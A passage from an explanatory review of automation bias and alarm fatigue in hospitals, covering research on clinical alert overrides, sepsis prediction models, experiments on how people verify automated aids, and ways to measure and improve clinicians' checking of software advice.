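More recent evidence suggests that a well-targeted alert can keep working for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert about prescribing common painkillers to patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of the alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no clear trend.

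The clinicians overrode the alert mostly for patients with a record of taking such a painkiller before, accepting it for only 40% of them. Judging from the paper's figures, they accepted it 96% of the time for the other patients. They were apparently using what they knew about the patient instead of dismissing the alert out of habit, though a patient who has tolerated a drug may still come to harm from it.

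### Three meanings of "alarm fatigue"

Researchers disagree about alarm fatigue partly because they use the term for three different things: exposure to many alarms, a feeling of being worn down by them, and a slow or absent response. Drew and colleagues use "alarm fatigue" in their title, but they counted alarms and did not measure how nurses felt or responded. Studies of override rates measure behaviour but often can't establish whether exposure caused it. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* includes both high override rates and a shift to quicker, less careful thinking in its definition, so a doctor who overrides alerts after careful thought would meet only the first part.

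A nurse may be exhausted by alarms but still respond to each one, and a doctor may dismiss every alert without feeling tired of them. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician who considered the hospital's alerts ineffective said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A researcher who measured fatigue by counting overrides would probably classify that clinician as severely fatigued.

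Questionnaires mainly measure how fatigued nurses feel by alarms, along with what they report about their own behaviour. Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues (2023) gave one to 400 Polish nurses in *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*. For *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, 70 German nurses completed a different one, the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire, and rated their own alarm fatigue from 0 to 100%. The researchers correlated the two scores. Agreement between the scores would show that the questionnaire captures what nurses mean by alarm fatigue, but not that nurses with high scores respond to alarms more slowly.

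The German nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not score significantly higher for alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. One might expect higher scores if exposure to alarms causes the fatigue, but the sample was small and days worked are a crude measure of alarms heard.

There seems to be little or no evidence that scores on these questionnaires predict response times. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence for exactly how it relates to the number of alarms. Researchers could test whether the scores predict response times by giving nurses a questionnaire and then filming their responses, adjusting for how many patients they had and how ill those patients were. Until someone does this, a hospital should not use the scores to decide which nurses are likely to miss an alarm.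 The scores may still be a good reason to act, because constant noise is unpleasant to work in even if nobody misses an alarm.

### Warnings from newer systems

Newer monitoring technology has not solved the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that patients wear, covers 48 studies of alerting. Effects were mostly negative in 30 and positive in 14. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and others deliberately switched alarms off. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, but they suggest that collecting more data can add to the burden.

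Machine learning could help by predicting more accurately which patients need attention. Hospitals have often tried it for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is hard to recognise early, but accuracy varies widely. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, which makes hospital record systems. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, so a doctor would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

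A different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, got better results at five American hospitals. Henry, Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed suspected sepsis in 38% of those. In a companion paper, Adams, Henry and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. The adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

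An evaluation rate of 89% is very high compared with how often doctors attend to most prescribing alerts. Better prediction may explain it, but so may the alert's appearance, the way the hospitals introduced it or how seriously clinicians take sepsis. The researchers can't tell whether better prediction made a difference, because they did not compare this system with a less accurate one that presented its warnings in the same way.

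The evidence from the lower death rate has a similar weakness. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise, or on shifts when they had more time, and those patients might have done better anyway. A trial that gave some wards the more accurate model and others the less accurate one, with identical alerts, would show how much accuracy alone changes what clinicians do.

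## Ways to improve checking

Telling people to check a tool has little effect by itself. Lyell and colleagues told their students to double-check every alert, but the students seldom looked up a dangerous drug that the software had failed to flag. Skitka told some students that they could verify an automated aid's directions and others that they must, and the second group did not follow significantly fewer wrong directions. Adding the word "Verify" to every message made no difference either. More promising remedies include letting people see the tool make mistakes and making checks quicker.

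### Practice with a tool that fails

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check more carefully after seeing a tool make mistakes. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that it might.

The researchers measured verification as a proportion:

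verification = needed readings opened / readings needed to confirm the diagnosis

Someone who opened three of the four readings needed for a diagnosis would score 75%, and opening other readings would not raise the score. This measure partly addresses Moray and Inagaki's objection to inferring complacency from missed failures, because it compares what people looked at with what they needed to see.

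Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked later ones more thoroughly, but the training did not prevent every mistake. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of the people in the 2008 study followed a wrong diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It was then right five or 20 times in a row before it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis:

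| | Had already seen a wrong diagnosis | Had not seen one |
|---|---|---|
| Needed readings opened (long sessions) | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis after five right ones | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 right ones | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis, overall | 2 of 44 | 9 of 44 |

Seeing an early failure seems to have prevented seven errors, but six of those were in the short sessions. The groups are too small to show whether the effect faded, which matters because a doctor may use the same software for years. Students who had seen a failure did not take significantly longer to check.

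After the early failure, students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking thoroughly throughout. A hospital that measured only trust might think the training had worn off.

#### People learn about one kind of failure at a time

Practice with one kind of failure does not seem to protect people from another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students on a similar simulator. For about half of them, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training. The rest were only told that it could fail.

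Students who had experienced missed alarms in training later checked the system more often while the aid was silent, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for the other students. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of them failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of the others. At the second missed fault, 18% and 22% failed to notice in time. The other students had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the first group had learned in training, but in a hospital that first failure might harm a patient.

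The practice did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed, and 74% of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which practice with wrong diagnoses did not make people check more often when the aid gave no warning. A hospital that trains doctors to use dosing software should therefore include both a wrong dose and a missing warning in the practice.

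#### Opening the right information is not enough

In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of 42 students with an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to check it. The readings clearly contradicted the aid, and 13 of 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

To find out why, the researchers interrupted each student in the larger experiment right after the decision and asked what the readings had shown. Five students had followed the wrong diagnosis after opening everything. Four of them could not report the readings correctly, and three of those four recalled a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

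Of the 77 students who caught the error, 73 could recall all the readings they needed. This suggests that making people state what they have read could improve checking. For example, a prescribing screen could ask for the date of the latest kidney test before accepting a high-risk dose. However, the students may have remembered the readings because they noticed something wrong, so asking for the date might not help doctors notice errors. It would also add time to every such order, and doctors could learn to copy the date without thinking.

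### Briefings, accountability and a second person

Skitka found that one form of instruction did help. She told some students that people tend to miss problems an aid doesn't report and to follow its wrong directions, and she explained how to avoid both errors. These students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directions, compared with 3.31 for students told only that they must verify the aid's directions and 3.84 for those told that they could verify them.

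Skitka's briefing took a few minutes and cut commission errors by about a third, but it did not reduce omission errors, and even the briefed students followed 43% of the wrong directions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is fair only if "prevent" means "eliminate". Skitka counted only the two kinds of error, so the briefed students may also have become slower or rejected more good directions.

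#### Being answerable for accuracy

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which accountability improved performance. But Wilkins notes that there is little research on accountability when people work with automation.

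What people are held accountable for probably affects whether they check. Our doctor has a reason to skip the three-minute check if the hospital holds her responsible for how many patients she sees, and a reason to do it if the hospital reviews the accuracy of her orders. But a doctor who expects blame for every wrong dose may also check orders that don't need it, or reject good advice because her own figure is easier to defend.

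#### Whether two people check better than one

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which the second member was also responsible for monitoring the system. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not report, or about 31%. If both members of a pair had watched independently and each had missed 31%, both would have missed the same event about 10% of the time, so the pairs would have missed about 0.6 events instead of nearly two.

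One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes as people working alone. But in her own study, the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do, to simulate a co-pilot's other work. A second person who is busy with other work, such as an overworked hospital pharmacist, may add very little.

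### Why a quicker check may help more than a warning

*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a patient-safety article from PSQH, cites research suggesting that people are less likely to question automation once they believe it is right at least 70% of the time. Most dosing software is presumably right far more often than that. A reminder that it sometimes fails is accurate but conflicts with what doctors see on nearly every order.

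A deeper problem with warnings is that they don't make checks any quicker. A check is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes. In the earlier example, where the software was wrong for 1% of orders, a three-minute check prevented only 1.6 minutes' worth of harm. Even if a warning led the doctor to catch every error, the check would prevent only two minutes' worth. A half-minute check would easily be worthwhile at that error rate.

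Doctors also have limited time. Suppose a doctor signs 120 orders per shift and can spend one hour checking them. Over 100 shifts, the software makes 120 errors:

| Type of check | Orders checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes, catches 80% | 2,000 | 16 |
| Three minutes after a warning, catches 95% | 2,000 | 19 |
| Half a minute, catches 80% | 12,000 | 96 |
| Half a minute, catches only 60% | 12,000 | 72 |

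(These numbers are invented, and they assume that she picks orders at random.)

A quicker check helps far more than a warning, even if the quicker check is noticeably less thorough. A warning might work better if it identified which orders the clinician should check, since errors tend to cluster in certain patients.

Experiments support the idea that people skip parts of a difficult check. Students in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues opened 97.6% of the information they needed when a diagnosis required two readings, and 93.1% when it required three or four. When they also had to operate the system to test the diagnosis, they completed 91.1% of the steps. The differences were small, but the students had trained on the system for four and a half hours in a separate session and, unlike many clinicians, had no patients waiting.

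Making advice easier to accept can reduce checking. One version of the diagnostic aid carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. Students with this version spent less time checking than those who had to plan and carry out the repair themselves, and they skipped more steps of the hardest checks. They did not follow the aid's wrong diagnosis significantly more often, but each group had only 14 students. A hospital that lets doctors accept a suggested dose with one click should watch for a similar drop in checking.

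### Showing the evidence beside the advice

The simplest way to speed up a check is to put the independent information next to the tool's output. Skitka tested something close to this with 70 students, who imagined flying an aircraft with a damaged engine. A computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, but the gauges indicated that the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges changed each time.

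Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students showed no overall bias towards the computer. They usually chose whichever source was more reliable. In her simulator, by contrast, students had followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong directions, even though they knew the gauges were always right. She concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at other information, rather than because they look at it and dismiss it.

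This is encouraging, but the students had no other tasks and read the conflicting evidence in plain words. Some of Manzey's students opened contradictory readings without taking them in, so a screen should draw attention to the disagreement itself. For the enoxaparin order, showing "kidney test: 12 March" beside the dose is better than leaving the test two screens away, and a message that the software has not used a newer result would be better still.

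#### Explanations

An explanation can help a doctor check advice or merely persuade her to accept it. Suppose the software displays the explanation that 80 milligrams twice a day is the standard dose for an 80-kilogram patient. This is true and reassuring, but it does not help her find the error. If the explanation gave the date and result of the kidney test the software used, she could compare them with this morning's test.

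A rise in trust or acceptance does not show which kind of explanation a tool gives. Some explanations in *Show me the evidence* may have raised both trust and acceptance of the AI's advice, which could be why the two rose together across all participants but not within any one group. Such a rise would be an improvement only if people accepted more of the right advice without accepting more of the wrong advice.

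A useful trial would include both right and wrong advice. If an explanation raised acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90% and of wrong advice from 40% to 50%, it would have made people accept more advice without helping them tell right from wrong. If acceptance of wrong advice instead fell to 25%, the explanation would have helped them check. Recording whether they opened the source data would show how they checked.

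#### Confidence scores

A confidence score could help a doctor decide which orders to check. In the earlier example, software made ten errors in 1,000 orders, and six of them were in the orders for 50 patients whose kidney function was changing quickly. If only those 50 orders had low scores, the doctor could check them all in 150 minutes and catch about five errors. Checking all 1,000 orders would take 3,000 minutes and catch eight.

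But a confidence score helps only if it falls when the tool is likely to be wrong. If the software can't detect that its blood test is out of date, it may give the double dose of enoxaparin a very high score. A doctor who skipped checks because of that score would be worse off than if she had never seen it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A hospital could also ask doctors to enter their own answer before the tool shows its recommendation. This prevents the tool's answer from influencing their first judgement, and they can then look more closely at cases where the two answers differ.

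Suppose the doctor works out the right dose 90% of the time and the software does so 98% of the time, with independent errors. In 1,000 orders, they would disagree on at least 116:

- The software is wrong and the doctor is right on 18 orders.
- The doctor is wrong and the software is right on 98 orders.
- Both are wrong on two orders, and may or may not agree.

If she takes one minute to work out each dose and three minutes to look up each disagreement, she would spend about 1,350 minutes. Looking up every order would take 3,000 minutes. If each look-up catches 80% of errors, she would find about 14 of the software's 20 mistakes by looking up only the disagreements, compared with 16 by looking up every order. She would also correct most of her own mistakes.

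Answering first works only if the doctor looks up the cases where she and the software disagree. If she always kept her own answer, she would give 100 wrong doses, five times as many as the software alone. The dermatologists in Küper's study, who answered first, rejected most of the tool's bad advice but also most of its good advice.

Choosing a dose before seeing the software's recommendation also would not have prevented the enoxaparin error. A doctor who hadn't seen that morning's blood test would probably have chosen the standard dose too, and then seen that the software agreed with her. That agreement would not have been an independent check, because both answers relied on the same outdated information.

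### Fewer alarms and clearer levels

Any fix for alarms has to reduce the number that need no action without hiding the ones that do. Adjusting the monitor's settings to the patient is often the least risky first step. The San Francisco patient with the known heart rhythm problem set off about 30,000 alarms in six days, and a nurse could have prevented many of them by changing the settings.

#### Thresholds and delays

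Widening a threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. In the earlier detector example, moving from the middle threshold to the one at which the alarm rarely sounded removed 4,240 false alarms and missed 150 more hazards. This could still improve safety if staff responded better to the remaining alarms. If they acted on 80% of true alarms at the middle threshold, they would deal with 760 hazards. At the wider threshold, they would have to act on 95% to match that.

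A short delay before an alarm sounds removes alarms for problems that go away by themselves. Many of the lower-priority oxygen alarms in the neonatal unit may have been for such problems, but the number a delay would remove depends on how quickly those problems go away.

Delays are much riskier for alarms about dangerous heart rhythms. In the San Francisco units, a 30-second delay would have silenced many alarms for brief episodes of ventricular tachycardia, but it would also have delayed the alarms for all 12 life-threatening episodes. It makes more sense to delay low-priority alarms and let the most urgent ones sound immediately.

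#### Graded alarms

Graded alarms use different sounds, colours or required responses for different levels of urgency. Staff in the Swedish emergency departments confirmed high-severity alarms much faster than low-severity ones, so they seem to use these levels. In the hospital with three levels of prescription alert, the software intercepted nearly all prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert but almost none that triggered a reminder.

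These differences don't prove that the grading changed anyone's behaviour, because the alerts graded as more serious probably concerned more serious problems. Grading can also fail if designers put too many alarms in the top level. Reminders are good candidates for removal if users accept them only 1% of the time, provided someone first checks whether the other 99% mattered.

#### Counting what the hospital no longer hears

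When a hospital switches off some of its alarms, the number of alarms falls whether or not patients are safer. To find out if they are safer, the hospital has to measure how quickly staff respond to the remaining alarms and count the events that staff missed.

A unit can check whether the alarms it removed were needed by recording them silently while someone else watches for emergencies, then reviewing what happened to the patients. This takes a large sample. If reviewers examine 300 silenced alarms and find none that needed action, the true share could still be as high as about 1%. To be reasonably confident that it is below one in 1,000, they would need to examine about 3,000 and again find none. A few weeks without reported harm after a change therefore provide very little evidence about rare events.

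### What hospitals can borrow from the cockpit

The most useful practice for hospitals to borrow from aviation is checking against an independent source. After the Melbourne accident, Emirates had two pilots calculate the take-off figures separately on different laptops. A hospital could similarly have a pharmacist work out a high-risk dose from the latest blood test without seeing the software's suggestion. A pharmacist who only confirmed that the order matched the suggestion would not notice if the software had used an outdated test.

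Hospitals can also ask staff to state a value instead of answering "checked", and always show each value in the same place on the screen. Both measures address problems that occurred in cockpits, and they add little work if a hospital uses them only for a few dangerous drugs.

Checking everything twice would be much harder in a hospital than in a cockpit. An airline crew calculates its take-off figures once per flight, while a doctor may sign dozens of orders per shift. If a second calculation takes two minutes, checking 1,000 orders would take another person more than 33 hours. Checking only the orders for the 50 patients with unstable kidney function would take 100 minutes and cover six of the ten errors in the earlier example.

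The two pilots also sit together, share one task and follow a procedure for when to compare figures, but a doctor and a pharmacist may work in different buildings and see different parts of the patient's record. Skitka's results with pairs show that adding a second person is not enough by itself. The hospital has to decide what each person will compare and with which source, and give them time to do it.

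### Measuring checking directly

#### Access logs

Most electronic record systems can log which pages a doctor opens and when. For each type of order, a hospital could list the information needed to check it and calculate the share that doctors open before signing. Manzey and colleagues counted only readings that students opened before they ordered the repair. A hospital should likewise exclude pages opened after signing, because a doctor who opens the blood test only then has not checked the order.

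Logs are most useful for finding people who don't look at all. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. But in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where nearly everyone opened nearly everything, students who caught the error had opened a similar share of the readings to those who missed it.

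Time spent on each page is not a reliable measure of how carefully someone checks. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than those who missed it, but only when the diagnosis was wrong. When the aid was right, the two groups spent similar amounts of time, so routine logs could not have identified who would miss a failure. Logs can also make a careful doctor look careless if a colleague has already told her the result.

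#### Planted errors

Planting errors shows whether people catch them, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know. In Biro and colleagues' study of message drafts, four of the 18 drafts contained errors. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error.

A survey alone would have given a much more favourable impression. Medical Economics reports that 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. It also quotes the researchers' suggestion that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were correct. That is possible, but four of the 18 drafts were wrong, so the tool was not very reliable. The doctors may instead have failed to recognise the errors.

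A hospital needs to plant many errors to judge how well one person checks for them. A doctor who catches only half of all errors has a one in 16 chance of catching all four in a four-error test. Even if a hospital tests 20 doctors on one error and 13 of them (65%) miss it, the miss rate among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

Planted errors must also never reach a patient, so a hospital should use simulated records or reliably block the order after the doctor signs it. Staff who know a test is running may become suspicious and check more than usual. If Manzey's results apply to them, some of that extra checking may last, which would be good for patients but make the measurement less accurate. The test also covers only the errors that someone thought to plant.

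#### Correction rates for right and wrong output

A hospital can also measure how often staff change a tool's output, but it has to separate right output from wrong. Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts corrected | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Right drafts changed | 220 of 900 | 280 of 900 |
| All drafts changed | 30% | 30% |

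Both clinics have the same overall rate, but clinic A corrects four times as many errors. Clinic B mostly rewrites drafts that were already right. A hospital should also judge whether each correction fixed the error.

Software can compare AI-generated drafts with real replies on a large scale. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that does this, which researchers used to analyse 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that editing fell by 26% and accuracy rose by 33% with the team's system, TADPOLE. The accuracy figure matters because less editing alone could mean either that drafts had improved or that doctors had stopped reading them.

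For prescriptions, someone usually has to establish which orders were wrong, and this takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a pharmacist would have to review about 2,500 orders to find 50 errors. At three minutes per order, that is 125 hours of work, and an estimate of the share of errors that doctors corrected would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The pharmacist may also miss the same subtle errors as the doctors. The hospital would then count those orders as right and overestimate its correction rate.
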